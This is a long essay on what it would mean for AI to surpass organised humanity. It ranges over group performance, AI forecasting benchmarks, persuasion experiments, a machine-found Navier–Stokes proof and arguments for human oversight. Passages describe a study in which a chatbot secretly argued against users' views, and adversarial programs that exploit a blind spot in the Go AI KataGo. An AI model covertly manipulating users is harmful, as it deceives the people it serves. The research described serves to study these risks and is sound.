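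Groups fall short of their members' combined strength even in a task as simple as pulling a rope. Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, reported in 1913 that seven men pulling together managed 56 per cent of their combined individual strength, and eight men 49 per cent. Both teams pulled about as hard as 3.9 men pulling separately, so the eighth man added nothing. Ingham and colleagues (1974) later blindfolded volunteers and put helpers behind them who only pretended to pull. The volunteers still pulled less hard than they did alone, so some of the loss comes from people trying less rather than getting in one another's way.

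Like people, chips lose some of their capacity when they work together, so adding up individual capacities overstates the total for both humans and AI, and there is no reason to think it overstates both equally.

### The best person at each task

A second way to measure humanity is to take the best person at each task. The AI has to beat the best chess player at chess, the best translator of Finnish poetry at translating Finnish poetry, and so on. This is the expert threshold without the word "virtually", and its practical advantage is that a tester needs only one opponent per task. But many tasks, such as explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient, have no rankings, so nobody knows who is best at them.

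The best performer in a population gets better as the population grows, but slowly. The AI Futures Project notes that the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the most skilled in the world. If ability at some task followed a bell curve, the best of 100 people would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Going from a million people to eight billion therefore multiplies total processing power by 8,000 but raises the best performer by only about 1.5 standard deviations. The AI Futures Project thinks talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, which would make the gain from extra people larger.

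The champions' level also rises over time as methods improve. The group says nobody can be sure whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but that McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. It argues from such cases that the current record in any field is a poor guide to the limit of what is possible.

The list leaves out anything that takes more than one person. For example, it can include the best aerodynamicist and the best engine designer, but not the work they could only do together.

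### Everyone trying separately

Now let everyone alive attempt the same problem alone, and keep the best answer. Psychologists call people who work this way a nominal group. The result can be better than the champion's because luck comes into it. If each person independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting on a solution, the chance that at least one of eight billion people finds it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1 - e^{-8} \approx 0.9997$$

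When each person has only a tiny chance of succeeding at a task, even someone a thousand times likelier to succeed than anyone else will almost certainly fail. But if the task would take more than a lifetime, none of the eight billion people alive could finish it alone. This is probably true of Bostrom's example, a computer chip that took 400 engineers.

Somebody also has to recognise the best answer. That is easy when the answer is a forgotten password or a proof that a computer can check, but picking the best of eight billion proposals for pension reform would be at least as hard as writing a good one.

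People working separately sometimes do better than the same number working together. Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) found that groups of four who brainstormed together produced about half as many different ideas as four people who worked alone and then pooled their lists. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) traced much of this loss to group members having to take turns talking.

To exceed humanity in this sense, an AI would have to give a better answer than the best of eight billion people's separate attempts. A fair contest would also allow the AI many attempts, because copies of a system can work separately. Nobody can run the full contest, but an open prize competition with thousands of entrants is a small version of it.

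### Organised humanity with a deadline and a budget

The phrase "all of humanity together" suggests people who cooperate, but none of the three readings so far includes cooperation. Comparing an AI with organised humanity requires setting a task, a deadline and a budget, and seeing what each side delivers.

Comparing an AI with humanity requires a deadline, because without one humanity's capacity includes everything people will ever invent. An AI that found a cure for a disease in a week would then not have exceeded people who were going to find it in 2090. The comparison also requires a budget, because humanity never puts everyone on one problem. A realistic budget is the largest effort that anybody would pay for. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, roughly one in 9,000 of those then alive.

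The AI side may also be an organisation. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes, as a minimum, a large number of AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. Dealing with them would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to another mind. If that is right, a lot depends on how much each side gains from good organisation.

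In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi build on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied both AI and public administration. They explain that individual people can take in very little of a complicated world, and that institutions make up for this by compressing it into summaries people can act on. A price, for instance, lets a buyer respond to a shortage without knowing what caused it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it, which made a national market possible. The grades also hid differences that mattered to farmers. Elevator owners bought grain and mixed just enough good grain into the poor grain to lift it into a better-paid grade.

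A bad summary can make an organisation stupider than its members. Farrell and Shalizi recount that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. The farmers presumably knew how much was in their own fields, so asking them separately would have given a better answer than asking the state.

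Psychologists have tried to measure a group's ability separately from that of its members. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into groups of two to five. Each group worked on a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the variation. This factor predicted how well groups did at a more complex task afterwards better than their members' average or highest individual intelligence did. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

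Other researchers disputed this. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and found little support for a single general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies and concluded that members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. This result doesn't settle the dispute, because Woolley's own team helped produce it.

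Even if Woolley is right, her factor can't be used to score humanity, because it describes how groups differ from one another and there is only one humanity. The groups she studied were also small and worked together for only a few hours, so the results may not carry over to an airline or a state. Her research and the brainstorming experiments do support the idea that the same people can achieve more or less depending on how they work together. Humanity's combined capacity is therefore not fixed, and a forecaster has to say which form of organisation the AI is supposed to beat.

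### Organised humanity with AI

The US Defense Department has a Terminology Program because the branches of the armed services use different words for the same things and so sometimes fail to coordinate. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be extraordinarily good at translating between such jargons. They also expect models to help large organisations find information they already hold, for example by combining the paperwork in a Nebraska field office with data from Florida and national figures from Washington. If AI makes institutions more capable in these ways, leaving it out of a measure of what people can do together seems arbitrary.

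Narayanan and Kapoor likewise count AI among people's tools. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that advances in AI can therefore improve "both sides of the human-AI comparison". They conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also hold that power matters more than intelligence. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes power from capability, which it defines as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Capability is a property of the AI system, while its power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. In the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, they count proving unsolved theorems as a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments as things that people let a system do.

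Narayanan and Kapoor say that, by the same argument, it would be absurd to test in a laboratory whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs. An AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher only if society lets it run large experiments on patients. They think society shouldn't and won't allow this, however capable the AI is.

The argument is right about the medical researcher, but it establishes less about power in general. Millions of separate users and companies decide what an AI may do, and they may not decide carefully. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly bypassing their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology with an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for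 a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The disagreement is partly about what counts as use. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed the chatbot's advice against their own judgement, which would be better evidence about power.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has been around for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that people don't have on their own. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers can't teach every line worker everything about making a car, so they pass on the most relevant facts about the wider process, which workers can use to improve their own step. Weyl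 sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships. He thinks that building it as something separate from people makes it more dangerous and less useful, because it loses their feedback and has no part in how they produce things.

Weyl's institutions meet only the individual threshold for superintelligence, and only at some tasks. No corporation could pass the combined threshold, because its staff are part of humanity. AISafety.info notes that corporations come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but that he reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

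Yudkowsky argues against even this limited comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Corporations far outdo individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. At work that people can't share, a corporation is about as good as its best member. A company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010 would have chosen its strongest player and lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of thousands of people who voted on each of their moves. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

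He also lists things that an AI might do and a corporation can't. An AI could run much faster than people do, while a corporation is limited by how fast its staff think. It could make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could also enlarge a single mind, whereas a company has to hire more people, who then have to explain things to one another. So Weyl's examples give no reason to think that a superintelligence would be as manageable as a company.

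Yudkowsky's Go example works only because he leaves out the company's tools. In 2016, a program built by Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players. Whether that made Google superhuman at Go depends on whether the program counts as one of Google's abilities or as a separate player. Weyl would presumably say the first and Yudkowsky the second, and the match can't settle which of them is right.

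One argument for counting AI on the human side is that it consists largely of human work. Writing in Fortune (2026), Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, calls language models the most powerful tools ever built for reaching the knowledge stored in humanity's "collective brain", and says they can reveal connections that no one person could hold in their head. Farrell and Shalizi make the argument more exact by describing a language model as a social technology that connects its users with the people who wrote its training texts. With access to the model and the texts, researchers can trace an output back to particular sources. Users feel that they are dealing with a machine, but behind it are many people. If so, asking whether the model is smarter than humanity is rather like asking whether a library is smarter than the people who wrote its books.

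But an ability can exceed its source, as when students surpass their teachers. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules. A better reason to expect people to keep contributing is Farrell and Shalizi's point that models, like prices and grain grades, are summaries that lose detail. Developers train a model to do well on average, which makes it worse in rare situations, often without any sign that the situation is rare. Someone with first-hand knowledge of such a situation may then have something to add. How often this happens is a factual question, and the answer could change as models improve.

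Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, doubts that people will keep adding to what AI can do alone, and argues that they may add nothing to an AI that is strong enough. If he is right, people acting with such an AI's help could do no more than the AI by itself.

### Comparing people plus AI with AI alone

An experiment can test part of this dispute. Let $A$ be an AI's score at a task when it works alone, and $T$ the score of people who have the same AI to help them. Then

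$$D = T - A$$

is what the people contribute. If $D$ is above zero, people and AI are complements at that task.

Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 questions right. A colleague replaces ten answers they distrust, correcting four that were wrong and spoiling six that were right. The team scores 88, so $D$ is −2. If the colleague had changed only the four wrong answers, the team would have scored 94 and $D$ would have been 4. To improve on the AI's score, the colleague needs to know some things the AI doesn't and when to overrule it.

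*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked on difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only the usual resources scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. These studies used AI that is now old, and most of them tested individuals with little training in working with it, so people may be able to do much better with AI than these results show.

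The difference matters because people who know they are making things worse can leave the AI alone and score exactly $A$. So if $T$ is the best that people could do with the AI, $D$ can't be negative, and no AI can exceed people who make the best use of it.

On this reading, the claim that AI will exceed humanity is false by definition. If an AI one day did all of science, medicine and engineering, and people could only leave its work as it was or spoil it, $D$ would be zero at every task because people would contribute nothing. The AI would still not have exceeded people plus AI. The parody about supersized machines mocked this way of counting.

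Narayanan and Kapoor don't always rely on the general claim that AI can't be more intelligent than people acting with its help. In their forecast about predicting elections, which they repeat in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, the AI competes against trained teams with "simple automated tools". The forecast is much more informative than the general claim because these teams could lose, since their tools are weaker than the AI they face.

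Testers also have to decide what "alone" means. Today's AI systems would soon stop working without people to run power stations and replace broken parts, so if "alone" is taken literally, $D$ is enormous at every task, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The medical researcher example raises a similar problem. If only people may run trials on patients, a team that includes a person will always do better than the AI alone, even if the person contributes nothing but permission to run the trials. Testers should give both sides the same permissions and physical help if they want to compare skill, but leave the permissions as they are in the world if they want to compare power.

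All five readings are coherent once someone defines their terms, but they differ in what a test could show. Researchers can estimate total processing power to within a few factors of ten, but that figure is a poor guide to what people or machines can achieve. They can also compare an AI, one task at a time, with the best person or the best of many separate attempts, but neither comparison includes what people achieve by cooperating. Organised humanity, with a stated task, deadline and budget, comes closest to what "all of humanity together" ordinarily means. Researchers can test an AI against it wherever somebody has made such an organised effort or would pay for one. If the human side has the same AI, a test can only measure the size of $D$.

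Forecasts like Musk's are therefore most informative if they compare the AI with organised humanity working without it. But an AI that won that comparison might still do better with people's help. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the best human organisation gets only 60 right without the AI. The AI then beats it by 30, and a colleague who knows which four answers to change still improves the result.

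## How AI has done against organised groups of people

Large groups competed against a single strong opponent long before AI could be that opponent. In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had 18 hours to discuss and vote on each move, and the move with the most votes was played even without a majority. Microsoft hosted the game, recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves, and set up a bulletin board for the voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

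Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996, so voting alone doesn't explain how well the World played. The improvement owed a lot to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four recruits. She kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the bulletin board, and much stronger players began to send her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

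Computer analysis later proved that the position was still a draw with best play after the World's 50th move. The World lost the draw on move 54. Three of the four recruits recommended moves that would have kept it, but the voters chose Krush's move, which didn't.

Many voters used chess programs and Kasparov admitted to reading their bulletin board, so the game wasn't a clean experiment. Still, the number of people seems to have mattered less than how they shared and chose between ideas.

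### Forecasting world events

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people already perform both tasks about as well as chance allows.

The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting has a ceiling and that the example is well chosen, but sees no reason to put the ceiling at the human level. It thinks someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits. In 2010 they would have put it at individual superforecasters, the small group whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be better than the previous best, and in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. The group adds that humans did not evolve to get the best possible score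 in a forecasting contest.

Such contests usually rely on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that happens scores $(1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Lower is better. The leading public comparison of AI with superforecasters, ForecastBench, adjusts this score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

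$$\text{Brier Index} = (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}) \times 100$$

Epoch AI explains that on this scale, 100 is a perfect score and 50 is an uninformed guess. Half the questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system is 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the others are between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures are compatible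 with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a test with too little data can also give high p-values. The institute notes that many of the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

AI reached parity with human superforecasters a little earlier than projected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

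The human side of this comparison is weak. It consists of 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the latest models answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas research on superforecasting has found that teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is sound. ForecastBench compares AI with the median of many separate forecasts, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

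A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to their wording. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20.03 points. The new lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals individually beat every bot. Professional forecasters can use language models too, so the contest was partly between AI and people with AI.

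Wilson also found that more bots did not make a better team. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. The performance of a group of AIs, like that of a group of people, evidently depends on its members and how their answers are combined.

In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. At the time, AI held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

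AI has matched trained teams but not clearly beaten them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. This result also fits the AI Futures Project's view, which is that AI will keep improving, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that it will level off at about this point. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July 2026, treats forecasting as a test case and predicts a decisive answer within two years.

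Even then, the two sides may disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* very roughly estimates how good AI forecasters could become. Suppose a market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happens. On these estimates, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent. That difference could make a trader a lot of money, but someone who only wanted to know what was going to happen might hardly notice it.

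### Whether the models copy market prices

A prediction market's price combines the judgements of everyone who bets there. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model could do well by repeating that price, and the benchmark would then be measuring human collective judgement rather than the model's own. Good Judgment raises this objection, pointing out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

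In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) tested the objection on 423,396 forecasts by calculating what someone who only submitted the price would score.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
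| Superforecasters (forecasts from July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most AI systems would have done better by copying the market. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, among so many entries, a few will look good by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that some superforecasters had made a similar point before the July announcement. They said that ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them was bound to pass the human mark eventually.

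Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. Without it, both beat the market. Cassi's average squared error is 0.022 lower than the market's (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' is 0.017 lower (0.002 to 0.035).

Copying prices alone can't explain Cassi's result, because its system scores 5.7 points more than a copier would. The superforecasters saw the prices too. The system may still start from the price and adjust it, but its scores alone can't show whether it does. The table also doesn't show how well the system would do without prices, because the baseline models lack its search tools as well as the prices.

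The Forecasting Research Institute has answered part of the objection. It had already disclosed that the best models on market questions had access to the crowd's forecast, and it designed the scoring so that a forecaster ranks above the market only by outperforming it. In July it also reported that AI had matched superforecasters in May on the database questions, which have no crowd forecast to copy. The institute acknowledges that these questions suit language models because they reward looking up a lot of data.

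Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market but no better, and it listed market trackers as a main source in its explanations. In this test at least, it seems to have passed on the market's collective judgement without improving it. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

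### Persuading people

The evidence that AI outperforms trained people is stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

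The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of about eight hours' paid research and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they still lost by 4.1 points.

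The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it was restricted to messages of roughly their length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

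This suggests that the AI won through volume, which an organisation can also supply. Each debater and canvasser typed alone and could not paste in prepared text. Several researchers feeding facts to one fast writer might have closed much of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI beats individual experts at text conversation, which is evidence about the expert threshold, but they did not test it against a campaign team.

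The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

In their fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

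Results like these come from people who have agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

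Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw it do so. Among users whom its arguments reached, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also noticed something, since they were slightly more likely than others to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

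Neither study tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People who change their minds about a policy don't necessarily act on it, and the new opinion may serve their interests better than the old one. Velez and colleagues also had no human persuaders for comparison. The donation experiment comes closest, because giving away money costs the giver something. If that counts as acting against self-interest, AI meaningfully outperformed trained people. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and people who give to a children's charity usually don't think they were talked into harming themselves. A real test would mean, for example, persuading people to hand their savings to a fraudster, which no ethics committee would allow.

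### The Navier–Stokes problem

AI has proved a mathematical result that the whole profession had not. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had wondered since at least the 1930s whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that the equations would give infinite speeds after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the prize rules allow. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

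Those figures multiply to 880,000 agent-hours. Nobody knows whether an agent does as much in an hour as a mathematician, but if it did, this would be about 440 years of full-time work for one person. So this was a large organised effort too, and few mathematical problems have had as many people working on them at once as there were agents here.

Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive AI help, that blowup can happen without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

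The proof shows that people had not solved the problem by September 2026, but it can't show that they were unable to. Whether they could have solved it depends on the deadline. No human organisation could have done it in 88 hours starting from scratch. Nobody knows whether mathematicians without AI would have done it by 2050, and nobody can test this now that the answer is public. If Buckmaster is right about the method, people working with AI were already close. His later proof makes it less likely that the problem needed a kind of thinking that people can't take part in.

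### How far these results reach

One famous success is also weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, because people hear about the problem that 10,000 agents solved but may never hear about any they failed to solve. To show that AI is better than the mathematical profession, someone would have to choose a list of problems in advance and count how many each side solved by a set date.

Each result covers a single field, while the combined threshold covers nearly all of them. But unlike Deep Blue, which was a narrow machine, the AI persuaders were ordinary general-purpose models with special instructions, and most of the specialised forecasting systems are general models with extra tools. Alexander puts ordinary general models only about six months behind those systems. Success in two such different fields is therefore better evidence of broad ability than two victories by unrelated programs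 would be.

All of these systems used earlier human work, as human experts do, so the important difference is whether they need people to keep producing more. Published mathematics stays true, so AI agents could go on building on it even if every mathematician retired. Forecasts go out of date, so a system that relies on this week's news reports and market prices would get worse if people stopped reporting and betting, unless AI took over that work as well.

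These fields also have unusually clear scoring. A computer can check a proof, an election has a winner, and a donation is a sum of money. Alexander lists other kinds of questions that still need testing, including conditional ones such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments ask such questions whenever they choose between policies, and they are much harder to score because only one policy gets tried.

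## Why very capable systems still make errors

A government that relied on AI for such questions might not discover a mistake until people had already suffered from it. This worry lies behind a common argument for keeping people in charge, however capable AI becomes. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, gave an early version of it. He wrote that machines more intelligent than people would make mistakes too, and that the damage might be much larger, even disastrous, if someone used them to shape a whole society. In full, the argument is:

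1. Every finite system makes errors.
2. Some of a very capable AI's errors would be grave.
3. People together can catch some of those errors.
4. So human judgement remains necessary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment. But the first premise needs a small correction, because a finite system can be perfect in a small enough field. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta finished an analysis of draughts that lets a computer play without ever losing. Running a country is not a small field, so critics can still rely on the premise for the case they care about.

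The seriousness of an error depends more on the system's power than on its capability. Fox recalls a trading program that lost the firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes. The program wasn't intelligent, but it could place orders on the stock market. One answer to the second premise is therefore to give AI less power. A handover gives it more, so anyone who proposes one has to accept that some errors would be serious.

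The third premise is harder to judge, because errors have several causes and people are much better at catching some kinds than others.

### Errors that more intelligence can't remove

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that had rounded one value from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one closely for a while, then diverged completely. Systems that magnify tiny differences in this way are called *chaotic*.

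Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If $\delta$ is the error in the first measurements and $\Delta$ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts

$$T = 2 \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta} \text{ days}$$

Measurements a thousand times better make the initial error $\delta$ a thousand times smaller. If errors double every two days, this extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times better extend it by about 40 days. The gains may be smaller in the real atmosphere. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, in which case each improvement adds less time than the one before.

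Helbing expects chaotic dynamics to limit predictions about societies too. No amount of intelligence would remove this limit, but many useful predictions would still be possible. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular July day two years from now, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than a day in January. An AI that can't predict far ahead can also keep adjusting its actions as conditions change, as a pilot does in turbulence.

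Other problems have a definite answer that would take too long to find. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A computer that examined $10^{25}$ of them every second would need $10^{147}$ seconds to finish, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Go programs therefore have to estimate how good most positions are, and some of their estimates will be wrong. A better method can sometimes make the calculation much smaller. Draughts has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, and Schaeffer's team had to examine only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Go on a full-sized board.

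Some facts come to light only through slow experiments. From the 1940s doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers in Boston linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who developed it in their teens and early twenties. A cleverer doctor in 1950 might have been suspicious of the drug, but could not have observed a cancer that did not exist yet. Rare harms also require large numbers of patients. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one case:

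$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

An AI could design better trials and learn more from old data. It might one day predict many side effects from biology alone, but somebody would still have to check those predictions.

Chaos, limited computation and slow experiments strongly support the first premise. They don't support the third, which requires errors that AI makes and people can see, because these limits affect people at least as much as AI. A parliament can't forecast the weather two years ahead either, and no committee could have caught the diethylstilbestrol error by discussing it in 1950.

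### How an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides a clear example. Players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Go programs have become much stronger since DeepMind's victory in 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

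Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, so it learned whatever beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which let the attacker end the game and win. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo wasn't searching ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

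The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

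Yet the attacker is a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's record, *Human games*. The attacker still beats KataGo, which beats professionals. People can learn the attacker's trick too. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

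In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs for this fault, and new attackers beat all of them, even though the fault looks easy to repair and is simple enough to explain to a beginner.

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but with some further training the attacker went from winning no games to winning 92 per cent. This took 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence.
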